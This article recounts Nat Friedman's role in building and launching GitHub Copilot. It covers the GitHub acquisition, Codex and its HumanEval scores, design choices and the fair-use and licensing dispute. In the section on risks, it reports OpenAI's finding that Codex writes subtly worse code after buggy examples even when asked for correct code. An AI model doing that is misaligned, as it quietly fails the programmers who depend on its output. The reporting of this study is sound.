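# Nat Friedman and the launch of GitHub Copilot

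## Friedman, GitHub and code-writing models in 2020

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. The suggestions come from a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text or code. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, built Copilot with the AI company OpenAI and opened it to outside testers on 29 June 2021, 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nat Friedman was GitHub's chief executive from October 2018 to November 2021, so he was in charge from the first experiments to the launch. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Friedman in March 2023, called Copilot the most widely used application of modern AI models until ChatGPT.

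### Friedman and the purchase of GitHub

Friedman, born in 1977, began his career in open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. In 1999 he and Miguel de Icaza founded Ximian, which wrote programs for GNOME, a free desktop for the Linux operating system. Novell bought the company in 2003. He and de Icaza founded Xamarin in 2011 to sell tools for building mobile apps, and Microsoft bought it in 2016. Friedman stayed at Microsoft and ran its developer services team.

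GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project sits in a repository, a folder that also keeps a record of every change, and the owner decides whether the public can see it. On a Microsoft conference call in June 2018, chief executive Satya Nadella said GitHub had more than 28 million developers and 85 million repositories. GitHub's *The 2020 State of the Octoverse* (2020) counted more than 56 million developers, and IT Brief New Zealand's *GitHub hosts more than 56 million developers in 2020* (2020) reported that they had added over 60 million repositories.

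The public part of that store is useful for training a model to write code. A model that learns by predicting text needs huge amounts of it, and programmers often leave plain-English comments next to the lines they describe, so a model can learn how a request relates to a program. Microsoft's ownership of GitHub didn't restrict access to this code, since anyone can download a public repository.

AI doesn't seem to have been the reason for the purchase, though. Friedman told Patel that he suggested buying GitHub to Nadella in his first week at Microsoft, in spring 2016, and that Nadella liked the idea but wasn't sure the company could get away with it. Later Friedman sent a memo. Developers, he argued, had started to make the software-buying decisions that IT departments used to make, and a whole generation of them had no attachment to Microsoft. If Microsoft bought GitHub and ran it merely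 competently, those developers might consider its other products. Nadella replied within minutes, then asked at a meeting whether $2 billion would be enough. It wasn't: Microsoft (2018) announced on 4 June 2018 that it would pay $7.5 billion in stock, with Friedman as the new chief executive. (Friedman's dates are a bit loose. He puts the memo about a year after spring 2016 and the deal three weeks after the meeting, which would land in 2017.)

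Many programmers hated the news, which leaked on a Friday. Friedman remembers a weekend of posts telling people to get their code off GitHub as fast as possible. When the deal closed that October, Friedman (2018), in *Pull request successfully merged. Starting build…*, promised that GitHub would operate independently and support any language, licence or cloud. His stated objectives were productive teams, access for developers around the world, and reliability, security and speed. On his first morning he showed GitHub's managers a public list of user complaints, sorted by votes, and asked them to fix one by the end of the day, then one every day for 100 days. He thinks this earned some trust but admits that nobody really knows.

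### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, where the two companies would build AI supercomputers. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's preferred partner for turning new AI technology into products.

Friedman credits other people for this. He told Patel that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, pushed hard for the investment, that Nadella decided to make it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, built the partnership because he knew he needed a large company's resources. Friedman also says he never asked Nadella why he invested, so part of this account is an informed guess.

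Better evidence of Scott's role came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) described an email from Scott to Nadella and Bill Gates with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", in which Scott wrote that competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried". Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership* dates the email to June 2019, the month before the announcement. Scott also complained in the email that Microsoft's core deep learning teams were very small. The email fits Friedman's account well, but it doesn't show how much weight Nadella gave to Scott's argument.

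The partnership gave Microsoft early access to OpenAI's next models. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. OpenAI continued to offer the model to outside developers through its own online service.

### How a language model completes code

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "for i in", a model with a lot of Python in its training data will put a high probability on "range", because Python programmers so often write that next. If c stands for the code already on the screen and m₁ to m_N for the tokens to come, the probability of a whole suggestion is the product of the steps:

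P(m₁, …, m_N | c) = P(m₁ | c) × P(m₂ | c, m₁) × … × P(m_N | c, m₁, …, m_{N−1})

John Berryman, a researcher at GitHub, described a large language model as "just a document completion model". It completes a half-written program the same way it completes any other unfinished document.

Older completion tools did much less. With IntelliSense, the completion menu in Microsoft's editors, a programmer types an object's name and a dot, and a list shows the operations available for it. Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues noted in *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) that most editors could complete only the names of such operations or their arguments (the values a programmer passes to them). After choosing the right operation, the programmer still had to sort through many possible combinations of arguments.

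Language models had also reached code editors before Copilot. Jacob Jackson, a student at the University of Waterloo, created Tabnine in 2018. It later used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to offer ranked lists of suggestions, which *Towards a question answering assistant for software development* (2021) describes as well under a full line of code. In May 2020, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues at Microsoft went further with a tool that could complete an entire line in several programming languages. They trained its model, a variant of GPT-2, from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of code from more than 52,000 popular GitHub projects. Copilot's basic method and its use of GitHub's public code therefore both had precedents.

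In 2020, models became able to write more code in one go. At Microsoft's Build conference that May, Altman showed a model that wrote Python from English instructions. WIRED later reported that OpenAI had made it by training an existing model further on code from GitHub, a process called fine-tuning. A VentureBeat columnist (2020) found the demonstration incredible but "not terribly practical", and thought that, at least for now, helping people write code was more useful than having a machine try to write it for them.

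GPT-3 came out at the end of the same month, with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Friedman told Patel that it blew his mind and that he wanted GitHub to build something with it, though he didn't know what. His engineers had been pessimistic until then. Albert Ziegler of GitHub recalled that someone would bring up general code generation every six months or so, and the answer was always that the models couldn't do it. When Friedman contacted Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, they told him they were already experimenting with code. GitHub would look for a product, starting with a chatbot.

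### Codex and its test scores

The first Copilot used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public source code. (OpenAI reused the name in 2025 for a different product, a coding agent.) *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made and tested the original model.

In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They trained models ranging from 12 million to 12 billion parameters on this code, using 100 billion tokens. Starting from a GPT-3 model rather than from scratch made training faster but didn't improve the final result, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Larger models were steadily better at predicting unseen code, with about a quarter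 less error for each tenfold increase in parameters, according to the paper's fitted curve.

Copilot ran on what Chen and colleagues call a "distinct production version" of Codex, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well Copilot performed. The size of that version is also unclear. GitHub wrote in a later post that Codex had more than 170 billion parameters, a figure suspiciously close to GPT-3's and far above any in the paper.

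To test the models, the team wrote 164 small programming problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. They wrote new problems because GitHub already holds solutions to many existing ones, and a model could have seen those in training. Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs plus a short English description, known as a docstring, and the model must write the function body. In one, the function must return the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The computer then runs the code against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, and the code must pass all of them. An earlier approach scored code by its resemblance to a reference answer, but two programs can look very different and do the same job, or look nearly identical when one is broken.

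The score is called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes its tests. Generating exactly k programs and checking them gives a noisy estimate, so the team generated n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that worked, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k chosen programs fail. The final score is an average over all the problems.

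Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them work. For one attempt, pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from the 10, and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives a biased estimate, which here is about 0.83.

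| Model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models without the extra code training | similar sizes | near 0% | near 0% |
| Tabnine (largest free model) | not given | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-3 a score of 0% for one attempt, but the paper plots a version with 12 billion parameters for comparison, not the full 175 billion. (The abstract also gives Codex a 100-attempt score of 70.2%, slightly below the figure in the paper's own results table.) The comparison with GPT-J is more informative. Outside researchers had trained GPT-J on mixed text, 8% of it code from GitHub, and a Codex model one-twentieth of its size did slightly better. On this test, having a lot of code in the training data helped more than having a lot of parameters.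 The comparison with Tabnine is less fair because its makers designed it for short completions, not for writing whole functions from a description.

These scores are now out of date. By late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they run and correct their own code along the way.

Even in 2021, Codex had major limitations. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. On a separate set of harder problems, most of which called for complete programs, the 12-billion-parameter model solved about 4% of the introductory ones on a single attempt and almost none at competition level. It also did worse on longer instructions. When the team strung together simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase", each added step cut the success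 rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps in sequence can generally program ten.

The 100-attempt score is also much less useful to a programmer than it looks, because someone has to find the working program among the hundred. HumanEval uses tests to find it, but in an editor there usually aren't any tests for code that doesn't exist yet, and nobody wants to read a hundred suggestions. Chen and colleagues tried to get around this with a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests could pick from 100. Without the tests, picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%, which is better than a single attempt but loses most of the advantage of making a hundred.

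## How GitHub turned GPT-3 into a product

The chatbot Friedman had in mind would answer programming questions, something like Stack Overflow, the website where programmers answer each other. He told Patel that code completion now looks like the "trivially obvious" use for these models, but it didn't in mid-2020. He put a couple of engineers on the chatbot. One was Alex Graveley. The other was apparently Oege de Moor, who had joined GitHub through an acquisition. (The published transcript garbles the name.)

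### The first tests

Thomas Dohmke, who later succeeded Friedman as chief executive, remembers the start as more of an experiment. He told Sequoia Capital in *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* that GitHub had early access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and that de Moor typed prompts into it on a video call while everyone else watched. AI Engineer (2024) reports another version, in which Dohmke thought colleagues had dictated the prompts. They asked for JavaScript, and the model put the curly braces in the right places. Then they asked for Python, and it could write that too.

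GitHub then collected coding exercises from its senior engineers, along with Python functions from open-source projects. By August, according to Dohmke, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on code could solve 92% of the exercises and 52% of the functions. He attributes the gap to the exercises' clearer instructions. GitHub's own history of the project gives a similar figure for the exercises, with the model solving about half at first and soon more than 90%.

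Graveley remembers much worse results. He told Chroma, in *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024), that the first model OpenAI sent wrote a correct function about 6–8% of the time. To measure this, his team would download a random Python project that came with tests, find a test that passed, delete the body of the function it tested, have the model write a new one and run the test again. With better models and prompts (the text sent to the model), the score rose to 15%, then 30%, and reached 60–70% by the time Copilot shipped about a year later. He recalls being stuck at 15% and thinking it would never work.

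This is hard to reconcile with Dohmke's figure of 52% in August 2020, which also came from Python functions in open-source projects. The number of attempts might explain some of the difference, as it does with pass@k. Graveley's team generated about ten versions of a function and used the test to find a good one. If each version had an independent 7% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the ten worked would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The match is probably a coincidence, since attempts at the same function aren't independent and Dohmke doesn't mention how many attempts his figure allows. But a model can solve half of a test set with ten attempts per function and still be wrong more than nine times out of ten when a programmer asks it once.

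That August, De Moor, Albert Ziegler and several colleagues wrote an internal paper titled "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" Mario Rodriguez (2023), in *The AI Evolution*, considers the paper a catalyst for Copilot and remembers a lot of argument about what the product should be. However, Rodriguez took charge of Copilot only in January 2023, and he credits other people with inventing it.

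### From a chatbot to grey text

Friedman told Patel that the chatbot made for fabulous demonstrations. In use, about 25% of its answers were incredible and the other 75% were wrong or useless. Someone giving a demonstration can choose a question that works, but a programmer with a problem has to check whatever answer comes back.

In GitHub's history, Ziegler recalls that the team tried putting the model into the code editor, saw how well it worked and forgot about the chatbot. But Friedman remembers four or five months of tinkering, with several dead ends. Rodriguez recalls another failure, an early attempt to use the model in pull requests, where programmers propose changes to a project for others to review.

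GitHub first tried generating whole function bodies in the editor. The programmer pressed a key, waited, and got several versions to choose from. In Lenny's Podcast's *The role of AI in product development* (2022), Ryan Salva, a GitHub product executive, described a side panel full of options, which he found distracting because it pulled the programmer's attention away from the cursor. Friedman thinks people liked the idea of several versions partly because each choice would provide feedback for improving the model. But reading several blocks of code took effort, and often none of them was good or the programmer couldn't tell which one was.

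The next prototype suggested much less code, completing single lines in the drop-down menu that IntelliSense already used. Friedman thought this was "definitely pretty good", but the menu wasn't quite right for it, and the prototype could no longer write a whole function in the same way.

As Friedman remembers it, Graveley found a way to have both. An editor can represent a program as an abstract syntax tree, which shows how pieces of code are nested. For example, a function contains a block, and the block contains lines. The cursor's position in this tree suggests how much code the programmer wants. If someone has just typed "def average(numbers):" and moved to the next line, the cursor is at the start of a block, so Copilot requests the whole function body. If they're halfway through "total = ", it requests the rest of the line. Copilot adjusts the number of tokens it requests and the point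 where it stops, so the programmer doesn't have to choose.

The last step was to show the suggestion in grey at the cursor, as Gmail already did when it completed sentences. A programmer could press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Salva told Lenny's Podcast that Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, had no way for an extension to display multi-line completions like this, so GitHub worked with the editor's team to build one. They chose grey italics to make clear that the text was temporary.

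### Why a tool that is often wrong can still help

Let p be the chance that a suggestion is right, S the time it saves if it is, and R the time the programmer spends on it either way. On average, the suggestion pays when

p × S > R

The numbers below are invented, except that the chatbot's 25% is Friedman's estimate.

| What the tool offers | Chance of a right answer | Time saved if right | Time spent | Average result |
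|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 25% | 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 seconds lost |
| One line in grey | 25% | 10 seconds | 1 second | 1.5 seconds gained |
| One function body | 25% | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds gained |
| Three function bodies | 58% | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 9 seconds gained |

The chatbot does worse because the programmer has to write out a question and then study the answer. The grey line is wrong just as often, but it takes almost no time to read. If the three function bodies are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one is right, but the programmer reads all of them before choosing, and the extra reading time cancels out the benefit. In practice a model's attempts tend to resemble each other, and if the chance rises only to 40%, the programmer loses 12 seconds. This calculation leaves out the time people lose when they accept code that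 looks right but isn't, which can be much longer than any of these times.

Copilot relies on code taking less time to check than to write. Graveley told Chroma that he can judge whether a piece of code is correct much faster than he can search through everything he might have written. He also found that programmers mostly react to what's in front of them rather than planning what to write and then describing it. That would help explain why people took to grey text after GitHub had tried asking them to state what they wanted.

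Speed also matters, because any time spent waiting adds to R. A larger model needs more calculation for each token, so its suggestions take longer. Suppose a larger model raised the chance of a correct line from 25% to 35% but took two seconds to respond. The average gain would fall from 1.5 seconds to 0.5. In practice, the programmer would probably keep typing, and the suggestion would arrive too late to use. Friedman said Copilot worked only once GitHub had a model that was small enough to respond quickly and big enough to be accurate. This is another reason to doubt GitHub's statement that Codex had more than 170 billion parameters, at least for the version inside Copilot.

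GitHub tested different delays on programmers, and Salva told Lenny's Podcast that the best was around 200 milliseconds. Rodriguez said that Codex often responded in under 100 milliseconds. The two figures may measure different things, since a programmer's total wait also includes the time a request takes to reach a data centre and return. Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next* reports that the team doubted Copilot would be useful until they had dealt with delays and reliability.

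GitHub also made Copilot more accurate by changing the prompt, which didn't require a bigger model. Early versions would sometimes suggest Python at the top of a new file in a C# project. GitHub's engineers fixed this by adding the language's name to the start of the prompt. About a month later they found that the file's path worked better, because a name like "connectiondatabase.py" indicates both the language and the likely purpose of the code. Ziegler later built a component that searched the programmer's other open files for text similar to the code around the cursor and added it to the prompt. People accepted noticeably more suggestions as a result. GitHub gives no dates for these changes, and some may have come after the launch.

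### Copilot's first users

According to Dohmke, GitHub gave Copilot to its own engineers in early 2021. Hundreds of them used it, and Friedman remembers that when he first looked at the retention numbers, more than 60% of the people who had installed it were still using it 30 days later. He thought this was extremely high for such an early version, particularly because Copilot keeps putting text on the screen, and people who don't like that will turn it off.

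He then said that "40 something percent" disabled it, but if more than 60% were still using it, fewer than 40% can have stopped. He was speaking from memory two years later, so one of the numbers is probably a little off, and the share still using it is best read as roughly 60%.

The bigger problem is that these engineers worked at the company building Copilot. Some of them presumably knew the team, and they could complain directly to the people who could fix things. Outside programmers might have been less patient. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that the engineers also gave Copilot a net promoter score in the 70s (the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a product at 9 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less), but this has the same weakness. Retention also doesn't measure whether the engineers finished their work faster or wrote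 better code. Still, programmers are picky about their editors, and this was pretty good evidence for Friedman, who had to decide whether to let outsiders try the tool.

### How OpenAI got GitHub's code

Salva told a different origin story on Lenny's Podcast. He was responsible for GitHub's infrastructure team, which one day noticed an enormous number of requests to clone repositories, or download full copies of them. The team wondered if someone was trying to knock the site offline. The requests came from OpenAI, which was collecting public code. Salva said this was legitimate and that GitHub stepped in before it caused an outage.

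GitHub then offered OpenAI a more convenient copy of its public repositories. It had already made a snapshot of them for the Arctic Code Vault, an archive that stores code on film meant to last thousands of years. Salva said GitHub gave OpenAI the same snapshot, and OpenAI's researchers occasionally came back for updates.

Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that GitHub gave OpenAI no special access. He said OpenAI got the code as many startups do, either through GitHub's API or from public archives such as Software Heritage. Both men could be partly right if OpenAI started by downloading the code itself and GitHub helped later. But a ready-made snapshot with updates is more help than most startups get. Salva's account is probably more reliable here, since his own team dealt with the problem. He also spoke in September 2022, two months before programmers sued over the training code, while Dohmke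 spoke in 2024 and had more reason to be careful.

The snapshot contained public repositories, which OpenAI could have downloaded anyway, so GitHub's help saved OpenAI time and reduced the load on GitHub's servers. Neither account describes OpenAI getting private code.

Salva doesn't say when the cloning happened, but Chen and colleagues collected the Python files for Codex in May 2020. GPT-3 came out at the end of that month, so OpenAI was gathering code before Friedman made contact. This fits Friedman's recollection that Altman and Brockman were already experimenting.

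### Who created Copilot?

In 2026 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, introduced Friedman on stage as "the creator, the architect behind GitHub Copilot". Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* records no objection from Friedman. Collison thought Copilot had launched in 2020.

Other hosts have given similar titles to other guests. Conviction's *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?* calls Graveley Copilot's chief architect, and Chroma calls him its creator. Lenny's Podcast credits Salva with leading its incubation and launch. Dare to Disrupt's *Developing the future of AI with poolside* (2024) says that Jason Warner incubated it as GitHub's chief technology officer. Aftandilian (2024), who works on the company's research team, GitHub Next, says in *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)* that the team created Copilot together with OpenAI.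 According to Syntax, GitHub Next began as the Office of the CTO, so Warner and the team may be credited for the same work.

Introductions like these usually give generous credit, and people telling their own stories tend to favor themselves, so it's more useful to look at who did which piece of work. OpenAI trained the models. De Moor ran early experiments and wrote the August paper with Ziegler and others. Graveley built prototypes and, by Friedman's account, thought of using the cursor's position to set the length of a suggestion. He probably also chose the name. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that a developer called Alex came up with "Copilot" because Friedman flies planes as a hobby and Alex wanted a name his boss would like. Salva says he only consulted a little during the research and took a larger role once GitHub started turning it into a product.

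Friedman contributed to Copilot mostly by making decisions. He decided that GitHub should build something with GPT-3, contacted OpenAI, assigned the engineers and wanted to launch once he saw the retention numbers. The only product idea he clearly claims is the chatbot, which failed. He may have contributed more to the design than that. A former colleague told Patel she was struck by how many of the suggestions and designs for GitHub's products came directly from him. But the colleague was talking about GitHub in general, and nobody who worked on Copilot credits him with a particular feature, so "architect" fits Graveley better.

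Friedman's decisions mattered a lot. Graveley told Chroma that the team was tiny, that many people thought Copilot was a waste of time and that nobody else wanted to work on it. A project with so little support can easily be cancelled after two or three bad prototypes, and it helps if the chief executive asked for it. But GitHub's researchers were excited about GPT-3 too, and OpenAI was already working on code, so something like Copilot might well have appeared without Friedman, perhaps later or from another company.

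The small team at GitHub also depended on many more people at OpenAI and Microsoft. Dohmke counts about three people at GitHub at the start and then five, but says this is cheating a little, because OpenAI had its own team and Microsoft had several working on research and on running the models. Friedman had to deal with all of them, which contributed to his leaving GitHub in November 2021. He told Patel that Copilot couldn't have happened without all three organisations, but that he was spending a lot of time coordinating people and found it less energising than working in a small team. He no longer wanted to be part of a giant company, but said he was torn about leaving because he loved GitHub and knew there was much more to do there.

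## The June 2021 launch and the dispute over training code

GitHub started small. In a launch post by Friedman, GitHub (2021) offered a limited number of places in the technical preview and told people to sign up that day. Copilot worked with many programming languages but did best with Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. It came as an extension for Visual Studio Code, and SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that testers would get it free. The extension had 325 installations when Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* covered the launch. GitHub planned to sell a paid version if the preview went well, and said it had to limit access because Copilot needed state-of-the-art hardware. (The magazine seems to have thought testers had to own this hardware, but the extension sent their code to a remote service that ran the model.)

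The launch post described Copilot in fairly restrained terms, as a tool that would help programmers find other ways to solve a problem, write tests and finish their work faster. Friedman was more excited elsewhere. He called it "like a piece of the future teleported back to 2021" in a tweet reproduced in Tsai's *GitHub Copilot* (2021). On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he wrote that the most common reaction among GitHub's own developers was the exploding-head emoji. One outside tester was also "blown away" after two weeks, although Copilot guessed the exact code he wanted only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, its suggestions were either rather good or completely off.

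GitHub also published a score from the kind of test that Graveley's team had used, in which Copilot had to fill in deleted function bodies from open-source Python projects. It got 43% right on the first try and 57% when it had ten attempts. If every attempt at every function had an independent 43% chance of working, ten attempts would have solved more than 99% of them, so Copilot mostly failed on the same functions repeatedly. The 57% is a little below the score Graveley remembers from around this time.

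### What "AI pair programmer" implies

In pair programming, two people write code together at one screen. Usually one types while the other checks the work and thinks ahead, and they swap roles often. GitHub called Copilot an "AI pair programmer", presenting it as a colleague and leaving a human in charge of the code.

The name also overstates what Copilot could do. A human partner can explain a line, remember the rest of the project and share the blame when the program breaks. GitHub warned in its FAQ that Copilot didn't test the code it suggested, which might not even run, so programmers had to do all of the checking. GitHub also said that Copilot cut off files longer than a few hundred lines. Programmers could use the suggestions anywhere, but at their own risk.

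### The third revolution and programmers' jobs

Many programmers wondered whether Copilot would replace them. By the time Visual Studio Magazine's *Will AI Replace Developers?* reported on the reaction, the Hacker News discussion had 1,225 comments and one on Reddit had 532. One person complained that developers had enjoyed GitHub as a free service without knowing that they were feeding the AI that would replace them. Others weren't worried yet. One argued that a programmer has to understand every line to use Copilot well, and could have written the code anyway.

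A Hacker News user asked Friedman how Copilot would help developers more than it displaced them. He replied that software development was entering its third wave of productivity change. The first was better tools, such as compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run), debuggers and new programming languages. The second was open source, which let developers around the world build on each other's work. The third would be AI. The problems programmers work on might change, he wrote, but "there will always be problems for humans to solve".

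This doesn't really answer the question, because there could always be problems for humans to solve and still be far fewer jobs for programmers. The history is better evidence, and the programmer and writer Patrick McKenzie made that case more fully. In a post that Tsai quotes, he pointed out that compilers automated a lot of programming and demand for programmers went up. He expected Copilot mainly to save junior programmers from staring at a blank page. A commenter on the other side pointed to secretaries, who became much more productive with email and online calendars, until managers started keeping their own calendars. Both outcomes are possible when a tool makes work cheaper. Which one programmers get depends on how much more software people want at the lower price and whether they still need a programmer to get it.

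### The risks OpenAI described

Chen and colleagues published their paper on Codex about a week after the launch, and it was much more cautious than Friedman's posts. On jobs, they thought Codex might make software somewhat cheaper to produce, but noted that engineers spend a lot of their time on other things, such as talking to colleagues and designing systems. They also worried that people would rely on Codex too much, because it can write code that looks right but does the wrong thing, and beginners are the least likely to notice.

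When a Hacker News user asked about security bugs, Friedman said he hadn't seen any reports of them but that GitHub wanted to guard against them. Chen and colleagues had already found that Codex often used clearly insecure settings when asked to set up encryption.

The least obvious risk was misalignment, which Chen and colleagues define as a model being able to do what the user wants but doing something else. To test for this, they gave Codex prompts containing examples of earlier code, some correct and some with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size. A model trained to continue a document tends to do this because a file full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes. Larger models are better at detecting that pattern.

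In his post, Friedman presented the same behaviour as an advantage: "As you type, it adapts to the way you write code". This helps careful programmers, because Copilot picks up their habits and the names they use. But careless programmers get suggestions that fit their careless code, where a human partner would ideally point out the bug, and they are also less likely to catch the errors themselves.

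### Friedman's case for fair use

Codex, the model behind Copilot, had learned from open-source code, and Hacker News users asked whether this was legal. Friedman, posting as natfriedman, replied that "training ML [machine learning] systems on public data is fair use" and that the output belongs to the operator, "just like with a compiler". He expected an interesting policy discussion around the world and said GitHub was eager to take part.

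In the United States, copyright covers original code as soon as the author saves it, even if anyone can read it. The fair use doctrine allows some uses without the owner's permission. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone takes, and the effect on its market.

Friedman linked to OpenAI's submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which argued that training is fair use because a model learns patterns from works and doesn't offer readers a substitute for them. Friedman said without qualification that training "is fair use", but OpenAI had also told the office that the law was uncertain, that this uncertainty was costly for AI developers, and that someone with authority should settle it.

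In July 2021, the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for people's freedom to study, change and share software, offered to fund papers on Copilot. The foundation sympathized with the critics, but in one of the papers, *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, Rothchild and Rothchild, a law professor and a computer science student, made a more detailed case that Copilot probably didn't infringe copyright. They argued that GitHub used code for a different purpose than its programmers did, since a programmer writes a sorting function to sort things, while GitHub used it to teach a model to write code. They compared this to a service that copied students' essays into a database to detect plagiarism, which an appeals court found to be fair use. GitHub copied whole repositories, but they argued that a model trained on fragments would be worse.

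On market harm, Rothchild and Rothchild thought a court might find that Copilot doesn't replace the code it learned from. Programmers could reply that they lost the fees GitHub should have paid them for training, but this argument is circular, because GitHub owes a fee only if the use isn't fair. Courts therefore tend to count only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop, and Rothchild and Rothchild doubted that a market for training code would develop.

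They also suggest that GitHub may not have needed to rely on fair use, because its terms of service let it copy, analyse and show users' code to provide its service. However, users who agreed to those terms probably had search and backups in mind, and a court might not read the terms as covering Copilot. It's also unclear why permission for GitHub would cover OpenAI, which trained the model.

### Licences and copied code

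Most open-source licences come with conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who copies the code to keep the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to share the program's source code under the same licence. Tsai's *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* reports an email in which GitHub's support staff confirmed that the training data included all public code on GitHub, whatever its licence.

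Whether ignoring the code's licences was a violation, as it appears to be, depends on whether training is fair use. A licence gives permission on certain conditions. If training is fair use, GitHub and OpenAI didn't need permission, so they can argue that the conditions never applied to them. If it isn't, ignoring the licences is a serious problem.

Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, gave the programmers a different reason for caution in a piece that Tsai quotes, where she found it astonishing that free-software supporters were now asking for the broadest possible copyright. She has a point, but the GPL has always relied on copyright, because without it nobody would have to follow the licence. Wanting to enforce the GPL against a company that sells a closed product is fairly consistent with that.

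Copied output is harder for GitHub to defend than training on public code. GitHub studied nearly half a million Python suggestions and reported that about 0.1% might contain snippets that matched the training data word for word. Chen and colleagues said these were common expressions that appeared repeatedly in the data. But programmers soon found Copilot reproducing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, whose source code is under the GPL. The function was probably easy for the model to memorise because so many projects had already copied it. The study covered only Python and the *Quake* function is in C, so the example doesn't contradict the 0.1% figure, but it does show that the copied code isn't always trivial.

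If 10,000 programmers each see 100 suggestions a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 suggestions with copied snippets every day. Rothchild and Rothchild add that the figure leaves out copies GitHub considered unimportant and near-copies that differ only in variable names. Near-copies may be common, because Copilot fits its suggestions to the names in the user's file. But many matching snippets are probably too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect.

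Friedman said Copilot shouldn't put GPL code into other projects and that GitHub was taking steps to prevent this. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, argued in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (2022) that Copilot left users to work out their own licence obligations without a reliable way to know whether a suggestion belonged to someone else. In June 2022 the Conservancy announced that it would stop using GitHub for its own projects.

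### Is Copilot like a compiler?

The second half of Friedman's reply is reasonable if it means that GitHub won't claim to own what people write with Copilot. Microsoft doesn't own the programs other people build with its compiler, and companies wouldn't use Copilot if GitHub might later claim their code.

The comparison with a compiler is a weak answer to the licensing question. A compiler translates code that the programmer supplies, and whoever owned that code still has rights in the result. One Hacker News user asked whether compiling the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL, would let him ignore its licence; it would not. Copilot also draws on code that the user has never seen, so the user can't check who owns it.

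In defence of Copilot, Reda argued that code written by a machine isn't a "work" under copyright law, so it can't be a derivative of anyone else's work. If she's right, Copilot's users are safer from lawsuits, but the purely machine-written parts of their programs may belong to nobody.

Some programmers were angry regardless of the law, because they had trusted GitHub with their work and it was eager for a discussion only after it had built the product. One commenter reminded Friedman that nobody at Ximian, his first company, could look at Microsoft's .NET code because of the legal risk, even though the code was open to view under a restrictive licence. Friedman was now telling programmers that a model could be trained on everything. The two cases differ, since Ximian's programmers could have copied .NET into a competing product, but it's easy to see why people thought Microsoft was taking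 more freedom with their code than it had allowed with its own.

### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, a year after Friedman left GitHub, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. In their complaint, they called Friedman's statement about fair use "pure speculation" because no court had ruled on the question. Yet they didn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement, the claim to which fair use is a defense. One practical reason may be that US authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and few programmers do.

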